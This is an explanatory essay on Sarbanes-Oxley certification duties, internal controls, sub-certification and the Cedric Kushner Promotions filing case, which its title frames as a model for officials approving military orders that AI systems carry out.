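# Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model for approving military orders carried out by AI

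## What chief executives sign, and why the law makes them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States federal law of July 2002 on financial reporting by public companies, those whose shares the public can buy. It requires each company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report, personally vouching for the report and the procedures behind it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies and securities markets, enforces most of these duties, and an officer who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison. The arrangement has drawn interest outside finance because leaders in other fields also have to answer for work that is too large for one person to inspect. Officials who approve military orders that AI systems then carry out are in a similar position.

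A chief executive cannot personally check everything in a company's accounts, partly because there is too much of it. A retail chain that makes two million sales a day records about 730 million a year. Checking one sale every second, day and night, would take 23 years, and sales are only part of the accounts. Many of the most important figures are also estimates, such as how many customers will never pay or what a half-empty factory is still worth, and checking them means checking someone else's judgment.

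### Enron, WorldCom and the defence of ignorance

Congress passed the Act in response to the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Enron, an energy trading company, had used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, announced on June 25, 2002 that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which let it report profits instead of losses. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

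Executives had legal duties before the Act. They signed annual reports and could be liable for fraud if they misled investors. But a quarterly report did not need the chief executive's signature, and an executive under suspicion could say that the accountants had prepared the figures, the outside auditors had passed them, and nobody had mentioned a problem. This could serve as a defence because a fraud case depends on what the accused knew or intended. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told congressional committees in February 2002 that he had believed the company was sound when he left it, and that he was not an accountant. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom testified at his trial in 2005 that he had left the accounting to his finance chief. Juries convicted both men, so claiming ignorance was not a safe defence, but prosecutors had to reconstruct years later, largely through the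 testimony of subordinates, what each man had known or intended.

The SEC proposed its own certification rule on June 14, 2002, before the WorldCom announcement, but Congress acted before the SEC adopted it. The Act became law on July 30, specified the contents of the certificate, and gave the SEC 30 days to put it into effect. In the release that put the certificate into effect, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the SEC traced part of the loss of investor confidence to a belief that corporate officers might not be paying enough attention to their companies' reports, or to the controls that generate the data in them.

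### The Section 302 certificate

Section 302 of the Act is the source of the main certificate, which the SEC enforces through Rule 13a-14 and a twin rule, 15d-14. Each of the two officers signs separately. Under the SEC's 2002 rule, two of the statements carry an express limit, the words "based on my knowledge":

- The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.
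- The financial statements and other financial information fairly present, in all material respects, the company's financial condition, results and cash flows.

The other statements carry no such limit. The officer states that:

- he or she has reviewed the report;
- the certifying officers are responsible for establishing and maintaining the company's disclosure controls;
- they have designed those controls so that material information reaches them, particularly while the report is in preparation;
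- they have evaluated how well the controls work and have put their conclusions in the report;
- they have told the outside auditors and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) of all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in internal controls, and of any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in those controls;
- they have indicated in the report whether the internal controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

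An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. Examples include a rule that a second person must approve any payment above $10,000 and a monthly comparison of the company's cash records with its bank statements. A material weakness is a defect in such controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the accounts. Disclosure controls are a broader category that the SEC created for this rule. They cover everything a company has to report, including non-financial matters such as a lawsuit or the loss of a major customer. They also include the channels through which this information reaches the people who sign.

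The statement on fair presentation also covers more than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules. The SEC left out any reference to those principles because it read Congress as wanting an assurance that the overall financial picture was materially accurate and complete. An officer who knows the accounts are misleading therefore cannot truthfully sign, even if the accounts follow every rule.

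In June 2003 the SEC revised the certification form. Officers now evaluate the disclosure controls as of the end of the period the report covers, instead of on any date within 90 days before filing, as the 2002 version allowed. They may also state that they had the controls designed under their supervision, which is closer to what a chief executive does than designing them personally.

The SEC required the exact text of the certification and barred officers from changing it, "even if the change would appear to be inconsequential in nature". A chief executive therefore cannot add that she relied on her auditors, or extend the qualifier "based on my knowledge" to the statements about controls. Because every signer makes the same promises, investors do not need a lawyer to check whether a particular one left something out.

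The SEC expected certification itself to take little time. It described the burden as "reading and thinking critically" about each report, and estimated that this would add five hours for the annual reports of foreign companies and the reports of investment funds. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), a short review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, gave five hours as the average across all reports, at a cost of about $1,125 each, for some 20,000 companies and funds. These figures were forecasts made for a paperwork statute before anyone had measured the burden, and they left out most of the work. The SEC assumed that companies already had procedures for gathering the information. It conceded that some would have to improve those procedures but did not estimate the cost. The five hours cover only reading and reflection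 at the end of a process that many other people have carried out, often with lower managers signing statements of their own.

Chief executives sign the certificate at fixed intervals. Companies also file current reports when something important happens between quarters, such as a merger or the departure of a director. The SEC did not require a certificate with those reports, although a company's disclosure controls have to cover them. The eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the government's online text of Rule 15d-14, still attaches the certificate to annual and quarterly forms. The chief executive therefore certifies a reporting period and a system of disclosure controls, and no law requires her to certify each transaction as it happens.

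### How an officer can sign truthfully without checking every entry

If the certificate said only "this report contains no material error", an honest chief executive of a large company could sign it only as a guess. Adding "based on my knowledge" lets an honest executive sign, because the statement is then true whenever the signer knows of no material error. But it also gives the signer a reason to know as little as possible. An executive who never opened a file and discouraged bad news could truthfully sign that sentence every quarter.

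The statements about controls remove most of the advantage of staying ignorant. The signer states whether she took responsibility for the controls, whether she evaluated them, and what she told the auditors. She can be certain of her own conduct without looking at sales records, so these statements don't need to be limited to what she knows. An executive who has stayed ignorant on purpose cannot truthfully make them, because evaluating the controls is a way of finding things out.

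As a result, a certificate can be true when the accounts are wrong, or false when they are right. Suppose two clerks conspire to invent $30 million of sales, one entering them and the other giving the required second approval. If the chief executive evaluated the controls properly and knew nothing of the scheme, her certificate may still be true. If a chief executive at another company never evaluated the controls, her certificate is false even if the accounts are accurate. Investors care about the accounts, which the law tries to protect indirectly by regulating what the people in charge can control.

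Two legal standards narrow the promise further. One is materiality. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's definition, under which information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant. A $2,000 error in the travel expenses of a company that earns a billion dollars is not material. No fixed percentage marks the point at which an error becomes material. In 1999 guidance, SEC staff accepted 5 percent as a rough first test but warned that a smaller misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

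The other standard, reasonable assurance, applies to the controls. They must give a high but not absolute level of confidence. The securities statute defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Collusion, as in the example above, is the standard illustration of why no one demands more. Requiring a second approval protects against one dishonest clerk, but two who cooperate can usually defeat it.

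How much the Section 302 certificate added to the law is debatable. The SEC wrote that the certificate created a new legal obligation for the officers but "does not change the standard of legal liability". The SEC, and in some cases investors, could already sue officers over misleading reports. On that view, the certificate matters in court mainly as evidence. A chief executive who has signed a statement that she is responsible for the controls and has evaluated them will have trouble arguing later that someone else was responsible for them. Judges have since had to decide whether a false certificate is also a separate violation.

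### The criminal certificate, the control report and the repayment of bonuses

Three other sections of the Act surround the Section 302 certificate. Section 906 requires a separate written statement from the same two officers with each periodic report that contains financial statements. Its text, which stands in the US Code as *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), is much shorter. The officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the securities law and that it fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results. They make no statement about controls. The required content has no "based on my knowledge" in it either. The limit appears in the penalty clause instead:

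- An officer who certifies *knowing* that the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.
- An officer who *wilfully* certifies, with the same knowledge, faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

An officer who signs an inaccurate report out of honest ignorance or mere carelessness commits no crime under this section, however bad the result.

Section 404(a) requires the company's annual report to include a report in which management accepts responsibility for internal control over financial reporting and assesses whether it was effective at the end of the year. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment, which in practice means testing the controls and giving an opinion on them. Officers who certify that they have evaluated their controls are judging their own work, and the auditor is the only participant from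 outside the company who examines the same controls and has to put an opinion on record.

Section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay certain earnings if the company has to restate its accounts (publish corrected versions) because misconduct left it in material breach of a reporting requirement. They must return to the company any bonus and any incentive-based or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty report came out, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that time. The section does not specify whose misconduct it covers. In 2010 a federal judge in Arizona allowed the SEC to pursue Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, although the agency did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud there. He later agreed to return $2.8 million.

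| Provision | Who acts | What they state or do | When they face a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, each quarter and year | Vouch for accuracy and fair presentation to their knowledge; state without that limit that they are responsible for controls, have evaluated them and have reported defects and fraud | When the certificate is false (civil action by the SEC; in some cases investors' suits) |
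| Section 906 | The same two officers, with each report that contains financial statements | Certify full compliance and fair presentation | When they know the report falls short (up to 10 years), or certify wilfully with that knowledge (up to 20) |
| Section 404(a) | Management, each year | Assesses internal control over financial reporting | When the assessment is missing or misleading (civil action by the SEC) |
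| Section 404(b) | Outside auditor, each year, at larger companies | Attests to management's assessment | When the audit work breaches professional standards |
| Section 304 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Repay 12 months of bonuses, incentive pay and share profits | When misconduct by anyone leads to a restatement |

### Proposed changes in 2026

The auditor's attestation is the most contested of these provisions because it costs small companies the most relative to their size. Congress exempted the smallest public companies in 2010 and newly listed ones, generally for up to five years, in 2012. The SEC exempted a group of low-revenue companies in 2020. A company now generally needs the attestation once outside investors hold $75 million of its shares, or $700 million if its revenues are under $100 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion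 and giving every newly listed company at least five years before the requirement could apply. According to the law firm article on Mondaq, the SEC estimates that the share of companies in the exempt category would rise from 64.6 to 80.8 percent. Those companies account for only about 6.5 percent of the market by value of publicly held shares.

The SEC acknowledged that the change would probably sacrifice some of the reliability that attestation brings, but judged the savings worth it. In a comment letter, University of Miami law professor George Georgiev (2026) supported simplifying the categories but objected that Congress had designed relief for new companies as a temporary on-ramp, which the proposal would make the permanent default for most of the market. He also questioned whether the SEC has the authority to do this. The proposal was still pending in the autumn. It would not change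 the certificates or management's own assessment, so chief executives at the newly exempt companies would still vouch for their controls, but no outsider would have to give an opinion on whether they were right.

A second proposal could reduce how often officers sign. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies replace their quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new form, the 10-S. A chief executive whose company chose this option would certify two reports a year instead of four. Both the Section 302 and the Section 906 certificates would apply to the new form as they do to quarterly reports, according to the law firm White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. This too was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when professors at the University of Pennsylvania's business school argued, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would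 Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

### Negligence, recklessness, knowledge and wilfulness

American law grades the consequences of signing a false certification, from no penalty to a civil penalty to prison, largely by the signer's state of mind. Any of these outcomes is possible when, for example, the chief executive of a retail chain certifies a report that greatly overstates the goods in the company's warehouses.

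*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. For example, a chief executive reads the report in a hurry and does not notice that inventory has doubled while sales have fallen. A careful executive would have asked why. Negligence is enough for some civil fraud charges by the SEC, but not for a conviction under Section 906.

*Recklessness* is an extreme departure from ordinary care despite a danger that the person knew about, or that was so obvious that they must have been aware of it. Federal courts have used versions of this definition in securities cases since the 1970s. For example, two warehouse managers write to the chief executive that the stock counts are invented, and she signs the certification that week without asking anyone about it. She knows there is a serious chance that the figures are false, but she does not know that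 they are, since the managers could be mistaken. The federal appeals courts generally treat recklessness as enough for civil liability under the main antifraud rule.

*Knowledge* means awareness of the fact itself. The chief executive knows from the true count that the report is wrong, but signs because she expects to make up the difference by the next quarter. Signing with this knowledge is the lower level of the Section 906 crime.

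In criminal law, *wilfulness* usually means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful. A chief executive who signs after the company's lawyer tells her that signing would be a crime would typically meet this standard. Congress did not define the word in Section 906, and the difference between knowing and wilful certification is small, since somebody who knowingly certifies a false report to a federal regulator will seldom believe it is legal. Even so, the maximum prison sentence is ten years longer for wilful certification.

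Wilful blindness, or conscious avoidance, falls between recklessness and knowledge, and it matters a good deal for people who sign what others have prepared. A chief executive who suspects that the counts are false and orders her managers to stop sending them to her does not literally know that they are false, but courts treat her wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The judge at Ebbers's trial gave the jury an instruction on conscious avoidance. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, the person must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Mere ignorance does not meet the test, and neither does failing to ask, unless the person chose not to ask in order to avoid finding out.

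*Blind signing* is a looser, non-legal term. Cryptocurrency users apply it to approving a transaction that their device cannot display in readable form. More broadly, it means approving a document or an order without knowing what it contains or will cause. It can fall anywhere on the ladder, depending on why the signer does not know. A chief executive who signs without reading the report is signing blind, and if she has not evaluated the controls, her certificate is false even when the figures are right. An executive who has read the report, evaluated the controls and reported what she found is in a different position, although she may have seen no more of the 730 million sales than the first.

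## How a company builds up to the signature

Every quarter, the chief executive of a retail chain that makes two million sales a day signs for a revenue figure that combines about 180 million sales. Suppose a customer pays $900 for a refrigerator on March 28 and the chain delivers it on April 3. Under American accounting rules, the chain records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which for a delivered refrigerator is usually when it arrives, so the $900 belongs to the quarter that begins on April 1. One refrigerator in the wrong quarter would not matter. But if the chain has 100,000 undelivered orders of this size on March 31 and has just begun to count them on payment by mistake, its revenue for the quarter is $90 million too high.

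### The sale and the software that records it

The sales clerk sees more of this sale than anyone above her. She meets the customer, takes the payment and agrees a delivery date. Her only signature is her login, which is under her own name, and she leaves the accounting to the software.

Most of the controls at this stage are automated. The till takes the price from a central list, so the clerk cannot enter one of her own. The accounting system holds the $900 in an account for customers' deposits and moves it to revenue only when a driver scans the refrigerator at the door. Each night another program compares the day's card sales with the bank's record of card payments and lists any differences.

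People handle what the programs cannot settle. An accountant works through the list of differences, finds the reason for each one and initials the page. After March 31, a colleague picks a few dozen large sales from the last days of the quarter and checks their delivery records. A manager has to approve any manual revenue entry, because a late one is an easy way to make it look as if a sales target was met. The accountant sees only the differences that the program reports, so she has to trust that the list is complete.

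An automated check works the same way every time unless someone changes the program. Access controls stop programmers from altering the live system and clerks from editing delivery dates. Change controls require a second person to test and approve each new version before it goes live. The head of information technology sees the log of changes, which she trusts to be complete, and at many companies she signs a statement each quarter that her staff followed the procedure.

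Hundreds of automated checks can depend on these two sets of controls, so outside auditors pay close attention to them. The standard for auditing a company's internal controls is *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to supervise auditors. *AS 2201* allows a shortcut called benchmarking. If access and change controls work, and the auditor confirms that a program has not changed since its last test, the auditor may conclude without testing it again that the program still works.

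The standard also warns that an unchanged program may depend on data that has changed, and gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The chain's revenue program similarly depends on a table of delivery dates. Suppose that in February the delivery company's data feed starts putting the payment date in the delivery-date field. The revenue program still runs exactly as it did when the auditor tested it, but it counts the refrigerator in March.

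### Testing the controls

A control can look sound in the company's manual but fail in practice, so the company has to test it. Internal audit, a department that examines the other departments and usually reports to both the audit committee and management, does much of this testing. An internal auditor might ask for 25 of the accountant's initialled lists from across the year and redo the comparison for a few of them.

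The PCAOB ranks such tests by how strong their evidence usually is. Asking people what they do gives the weakest evidence and is never enough by itself. Watching them do it is better, inspecting the documents is better still, and repeating the control gives the strongest evidence. The standard also distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A review of late sales that doesn't include delivery records is badly designed, and would miss the refrigerator even if the accountant performed it perfectly. If the review is well designed but she skips it in busy weeks, the fault is in its operation. An auditor also may not conclude that a control works merely because no error has turned up.

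The internal auditor signs a report on what she tested and assumes that the rest of the year was similar. She also works for the company whose controls she judges. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to call a defect a material weakness when it concerned the "tone at the top" than when it concerned a specific process. This tone is senior management's attitude towards honest reporting. A bad tone can weaken every process in the company, and the managers who set it often read the internal auditor's report.

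To decide whether all these controls add up to an effective system, management needs a yardstick. SEC rules require it to use a recognised framework, and most American companies choose the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. COSO divides internal control into five components:

- The *control environment* covers the company's standards of conduct and lines of authority. It includes whether a division head who reports a bad quarter can expect fair treatment.
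- *Risk assessment* means working out what could go wrong, such as a sale landing in the wrong quarter.
- *Control activities* are the checks themselves, including the delivery scan and the accountant's review.
- *Information and communication* covers whether the accounts department hears about it when the warehouse has trouble with its delivery data.
- *Monitoring* means checking that the other components still work, which is what internal audit does.

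All five components of the framework have to be present and working together. A chain with excellent delivery scans can therefore still fail if nobody tells the accountants that the scanners have broken down. The outside auditor has to judge the company by the same framework as management. This makes their opinions comparable, but it also means that both are likely to miss anything the framework overlooks.

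### Sub-certification

Before the chief executive signs, she usually collects sub-certifications, which are signed statements from lower managers that she relies on. Neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the SEC's rules require them. At the chain, the head of the appliance division might state that, to her knowledge, her division's revenue is complete and recorded in the right quarter, her staff carried out their controls, and she has reported every exception. The division head has seen the results next to the budget and last year's figures, and she has talked to her staff. She probably hasn't looked at any delivery records. She relies on her managers and on revenue reports from the same system head office uses.

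EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (July 2026) gives recent figures on sub-certification. The report draws on a survey of 102 companies by EY, an accounting firm, and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, in November and December 2025. EY sells advice on sub-certification, and its recommendations include specialised software and regular training for those who sign. The respondents belonged to an association for people who work on corporate governance, so their companies may be more organised about sub-certification than most.

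Of these companies, 92 percent routinely require at least one employee to sub-certify each quarter. Half have between 11 and 30 people sign, and a quarter have 51 or more. The signers are mostly senior:

| Who regularly sub-certifies | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 96% |
| Legal | 83% |
| Heads of segments or business units | 81% |
| Information technology | 71% |
| Internal audit | 59% |
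| Sales | 18% |
| Regional leaders | 15% |

At 71 percent of companies, top executives other than the two certifying officers also sign, while only 9 percent ask managers at the level below director to do so. Half include the "control owners", the people responsible for particular controls. The clerk who sold the refrigerator and the manager of the warehouse where it stood on March 31 would seldom be asked to sign.

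About 79 percent of companies send out the forms after the quarter has ended, and most allow no more than two weeks for an answer. This timing lets managers report problems that came up while the accountants were closing the books, but they have to answer at the busiest point of the quarter. When a form comes back late or incomplete, about three quarters of the companies follow up informally, and 14 percent automatically pass the matter to the next level of management.

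### The two committees

The draft report then goes to a disclosure committee, if the company has one. In its 2002 rule, the SEC chose not to require a particular procedure for evaluating disclosure controls, but it recommended that companies set up a committee to consider which information is material and what they have to disclose. The committee reports to senior management and typically includes the controller, who runs the accounting department, and the company's top lawyer.

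The chain's disclosure committee reads the draft, asks why appliance revenue rose in a slow quarter, and decides whether the report needs to explain it. Its members may sign a memorandum recommending the report to the two certifying officers. They have seen totals and explanations, but take the underlying records on trust. They may not see the sub-certifications either, since 44 percent of the companies in EY's survey run sub-certification separately from the disclosure committee. In that case, the committee could discuss appliance revenue without knowing that a division head had reported a problem with delivery dates.

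The audit committee consists of directors who are not executives of the company. It meets with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, and can question each in private. In the EY survey, 62 percent of companies report sub-certification results to the committee, most often by giving a brief oral summary or mentioning only unusual answers. Once a year the committee members put their names to a short report recommending that the board include the audited accounts in the annual report. They rarely examine records themselves, so they depend on what management and the auditors choose to tell them, and their main protection is that they can hear from people who do not work for the chief executive.

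### The outside auditor

The outside auditor starts from the finished accounts and works downwards, which the PCAOB calls a top-down approach. A large company has thousands of controls, and most of them could fail without causing a material error. Starting at the top shows which ones are worth testing. For the chain's revenue, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor looks at the company as a whole, including management's attitude, the process for closing the books, and the controls that should stop executives from overriding everyone else's.
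2. The auditor identifies the accounts in which a material error is reasonably possible. Revenue is almost always among them.
3. For each account, the auditor asks which of its implied claims could be false. A revenue figure implies, among other things, that the sales took place, that none is missing and that the amounts are right. The refrigerator bears on the first claim, because on March 31 the sale had not yet happened for accounting purposes.
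4. The auditor asks what could go wrong, and often follows one transaction through the whole system, using the same documents and software as the staff. In this "walkthrough" the auditor would trace an order from the till to the delivery scan and on to the accounts, and question the people at each stage.
5. The auditor picks the controls that address the risk, and tests their design and operation.

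The auditor can use internal audit's work to save time, but only after assessing the competence and objectivity of the people who did it. Under the standard, the auditor can't use the work of anyone with little objectivity, however competent. As the risk rises, auditors have to do more of the testing themselves. The auditor then issues an opinion, signed in the audit firm's name, on whether the company's controls were effective. If the controls have a material weakness, the opinion must be adverse, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

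That opinion describes the controls at the end of the year. The PCAOB does not require auditors to gather sufficient evidence for each quarter separately. According to the law firm article on Mondaq, the auditor reviews the quarterly accounts but does not audit them. A review consists mainly of questioning management and comparing figures. When the chief executive certifies the first quarter's revenue in early May, the latest outside opinion on her controls describes them as they stood on December 31, before the data feed broke in February.

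Auditors also have to take some things on management's word. The PCAOB requires them to get a letter in which management states, among other things, that it has told them about every control deficiency it found and any fraud involving senior managers. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. A false letter is harder to deal with than a refusal. The SEC charged that the chief executive and finance chief of QSGI, a seller of computer equipment, had signed Section 302 certificates falsely stating that they had disclosed all significant deficiencies to the auditors. The finance chief settled without admitting or denying the findings.

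In the same letter, management has to confirm that it did not base its assessment of the controls on the auditor's procedures. Without this rule, the chief executive could rely on the auditor while the auditor relied on her.

Before she signs the Section 302 and Section 906 certificates, the chief executive has read the draft report, heard from the disclosure committee, seen a list of known control defects, and received the sub-certifications or a summary of them. She may not have seen a record of any individual sale. She trusts what everyone below her has signed, including whatever they took on trust themselves.

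### How much three checks are worth

Suppose three checks can catch an error in revenue before the report is published. The accountant's review of late sales misses 10 percent of errors, the division head's review of her results misses 20 percent, and internal audit's tests miss 30 percent. These figures are invented, and real companies rarely have such figures, since the PCAOB lets auditors judge the risk of a misstatement without putting a number on it.

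If the checks are independent, an error that one check misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next, so the three miss rates can be multiplied: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check misses 100, the second misses 20 of those, and the third misses 6 of those 20. Only those 6 reach the report, even though the best of the three checks misses 10 percent of errors on its own.

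Now suppose that all three rely on the table of delivery dates that the broken feed has filled with payment dates. The accountant looks up the refrigerator and sees March 28 listed as the delivery date. The division head reads a revenue report that agrees with the table. The internal auditor repeats the accountant's check and gets the same answer. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault defeats several checks at once because they share a source. In the worst case, the other two also miss all 100 errors that get past the accountant, so 10 percent of the errors reach the report, almost 17 times as many as before. The share cannot go higher because the accountant still catches the other 900.

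Even a partial overlap can do most of this damage. Suppose the bad table hides 50 of the 1,000 errors from every check that uses it, and the three checks miss the other 950 independently, at rates that keep their overall miss rates at 10, 20 and 30 percent. About 2 of the 950 get through, along with all 50 hidden ones, so roughly 5.2 percent of errors reach the report. Even a flawless fourth check would catch only those 2 if it used the same table. A check that missed half of all errors but used a separate source, such as a count of the refrigerators still in the warehouse on March 31, would cut the total from 52 to 26.

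Layers of checking therefore add assurance only to the extent that they are independent of one another, so the number of signatures under a revenue figure is a poor guide to its reliability. Even a check against an outside source can fail to test whether the figure is right. The chain's nightly comparison with the bank would correctly confirm that the customer paid $900 in March, but not that the revenue was recorded correctly.

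People can be a shared source of error, as data can. *Subordinates as the First Line of Defense against Biased Financial Reporting* reports an experiment on how willing subordinates are to restrain a manager who wants slanted figures. Those who felt close to the manager supplied more biased numbers, even though the pay scheme made complying costly. If the appliance division's accountant, finance manager and head all want to please the same boss, their three signatures may provide little more assurance than one. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how much one control relies on another.

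### Does a sub-certification add anything?

Sub-certifications are especially open to this problem because most signers report, directly or indirectly, to the executive who will rely on their certifications. Critics add that the practice spreads blame downward without giving anyone new knowledge. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies preparing their certificates, warns that responsibility may shift to someone else or become unclear. It adds that junior managers' signatures do not replace the chief executive's own diligence.

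Some of the answers in the EY survey support the critics. Many companies said that sub-certification had rarely or never turned up a concern that needed further work. About a third had no formal process for examining such concerns, and only 3 percent gave signers mandatory, recurring training. Sub-certification might turn up few concerns because a company has few problems or because managers sign without checking, and the survey results do not show which.

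Sub-certification may even discourage employees who know about fraud from reporting it. In *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) gave participants a case in which an employee knows that a superior has committed fraud. In one version, the superior had also signed a sub-certification stating there was no fraud. Participants who read that version were less willing to report the fraud, partly because they felt less personal responsibility to do so. It made no difference whether the fraud was discovered before or after the company filed its report. What people say they would do in a hypothetical case is weaker evidence than what employees actually do, but the result counts against sub-certification because subordinates are often the only people who know about a manager's fraud.

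The effect of sub-certification on honest work seems to depend on how well subordinates get on with their manager. Vance (2010), in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, measured how much effort subordinates put into reporting an accurate accounting estimate. Having to sub-certify raised the effort of those who got on badly with their manager and lowered it among those who got on well. The second group had been working harder to begin with, so a company that requires everyone to sign could lose some of the care its employees were already taking.

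The case for sub-certification is that it forces bad news into writing. A division head who knows about the delivery dates might never raise them in a meeting, but if she has to answer a question about them on a form, she must either report the problem or sign a false statement. If she reports it, the chief executive will find it hard to claim later that nobody told her. If no form reports a problem, the forms help the chief executive, because they are evidence that she did not know the report was wrong, and a conviction under Section 906 requires that knowledge. The chief executive therefore has a reason to prefer questions that are easy to answer.

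Regulators can also act on the division head's signature. Cooley PubCo (2020) describes SEC charges against John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the bank's main retail division. The SEC alleged that the two had misled investors about the division's success, in particular about a measure of how many products the bank sold to each customer, and that misleading sub-certifications and certifications were part of the deception. Stumpf agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle. The sub-certification made it easier to hold the division's head responsible, but it did not keep the misleading figures out of the bank's reports.

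How much a signer has to check depends on what the form asks. In the EY survey, 85 percent of companies ask signers to acknowledge that they have complied with the internal controls in their area, and 68 percent send every signer the same form. The head of the appliance division can sign a general acknowledgement like that without talking to anyone. If the form asks how many refrigerators customers had paid for but not received by March 31, she has to send somebody to the warehouse to count them.

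## Signing without a basis: Cedric Kushner Promotions and Basin Water

In a careful company, the chief executive signs only after the accountants, managers and auditors have finished. At Cedric Kushner Promotions, a New York boxing promoter with about a dozen staff, the chief executive signed for the annual report in May 2003 while the auditors were still working on it. That evening the company filed the report with forged audit signatures and his Section 302 certificate attached. The certification requirement was then less than a year old. The case is a rare detailed record of how an officer came to sign a certificate without knowing what he was certifying.

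### The night of May 20, 2003

The company had gone public in April 2002 by merging with a shell company, and this was its first annual report. Its founder and chief executive, Cedric Kushner, owned about half the shares. He had also lent the company about $1 million and guaranteed at least $600,000 of its debts.

The report was due at the end of March. The outside auditor, BDO Seidman, resigned on April 2 but agreed to review the older figures it had audited. Another firm, Marcum & Kliegman, took over the next day. The company missed an extended deadline in April, and its lawyers warned that the shares would be removed from the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small companies, unless it filed by 5:30 p.m. on May 20. According to the SEC, Kushner meant to raise money soon and thought even a brief delisting could do great damage.

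The times below come from federal district judge Griesa's (2006) opinion in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc.*, except those that only the SEC alleged.

At about 1:30 a.m. David Bukzin, the Marcum partner in charge of the audit, called Kushner, the finance chief James DiLorenzo, and John Yeend, an outside accountant whose firm kept the company's books. Bukzin told them that documents were missing and the audit might not be ready in time. The SEC alleged that Kushner accused the auditors of trying to put him out of business, and that they agreed to work through the night. Steven Angel, a director and consultant in his twenties, got to the office at about 2:00 and began finding papers and faxing them to the accountants. He sent the last one, a document about a lawsuit, at about 7:00.

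Around noon the company's lawyer repeated the warning about delisting. Sometime that afternoon Angel took Kushner a draft of the report and several blank signature pages. The SEC alleged that Kushner also called the auditors before the deadline to thank them for working overnight, and that they told him they still did not expect to meet it. The deadline passed, and Angel went home at about 6:00.

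The SEC's electronic filing system stayed open until 10:00, and DiLorenzo and Yeend kept working to meet that deadline. At 6:46 Bukzin emailed Angel and DiLorenzo that his firm had not reviewed the latest draft and could not authorise a filing that included its audit opinion. The SEC alleged that BDO Seidman also complained twice that evening that the company had not dealt with all of BDO's comments. Angel read Bukzin's email at home and phoned DiLorenzo. DiLorenzo told him it "wasn't an issue", because he had been in regular contact with Bukzin and believed he had permission to file.

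DiLorenzo gave the final approval at about 9:43. The report went out with computer-typed signatures of both audit firms, neither of which had consented. It was still officially late, because the filing system stamps anything that arrives after 5:30 with the next day's date.

The SEC alleged that the filing also misstated the company's cash flow, showing a cash deficit of about $4 million when the true balance was zero, and $5.6 million spent on operations when the true figure was $846,433. Both audit firms protested the next morning. On May 23 the company filed a second version without any audit reports, and this time Kushner and DiLorenzo attached no certificates. According to the SEC, the second version repeated some of the errors and added others. The company filed corrected, audited accounts on June 27.

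### Two accounts of one signature

In its March 2004 complaint, the SEC alleged that Kushner signed the report and the certificate without reading either. It alleged that he took no steps to check their accuracy and relied only on Angel, who had told him the documents were ready to sign.

Griesa set out a different version two years later. In it, Angel and Kushner both understood when Angel brought the papers that the report was unfinished, and that the signature pages were to be held until the accountants and auditors had completed the report and authorised its filing. Angel gave no assurance that the draft was accurate or complete. Both men also stated that Kushner habitually signed such documents without reading them, on the understanding that others would hold his signature until the corrections and approvals were in.

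Griesa's version has better support. The SEC conceded that Angel's testimony was true and offered no evidence against what the two men said about the signature pages. But Angel was a defendant with an obvious interest in denying that he had given any assurance, and Kushner, who had already settled, never had to defend his account at a trial. Griesa was deciding whether Angel was liable and did not discuss the certificate. He described only signature pages, whereas the SEC alleged that Kushner signed the report and the certificate together.

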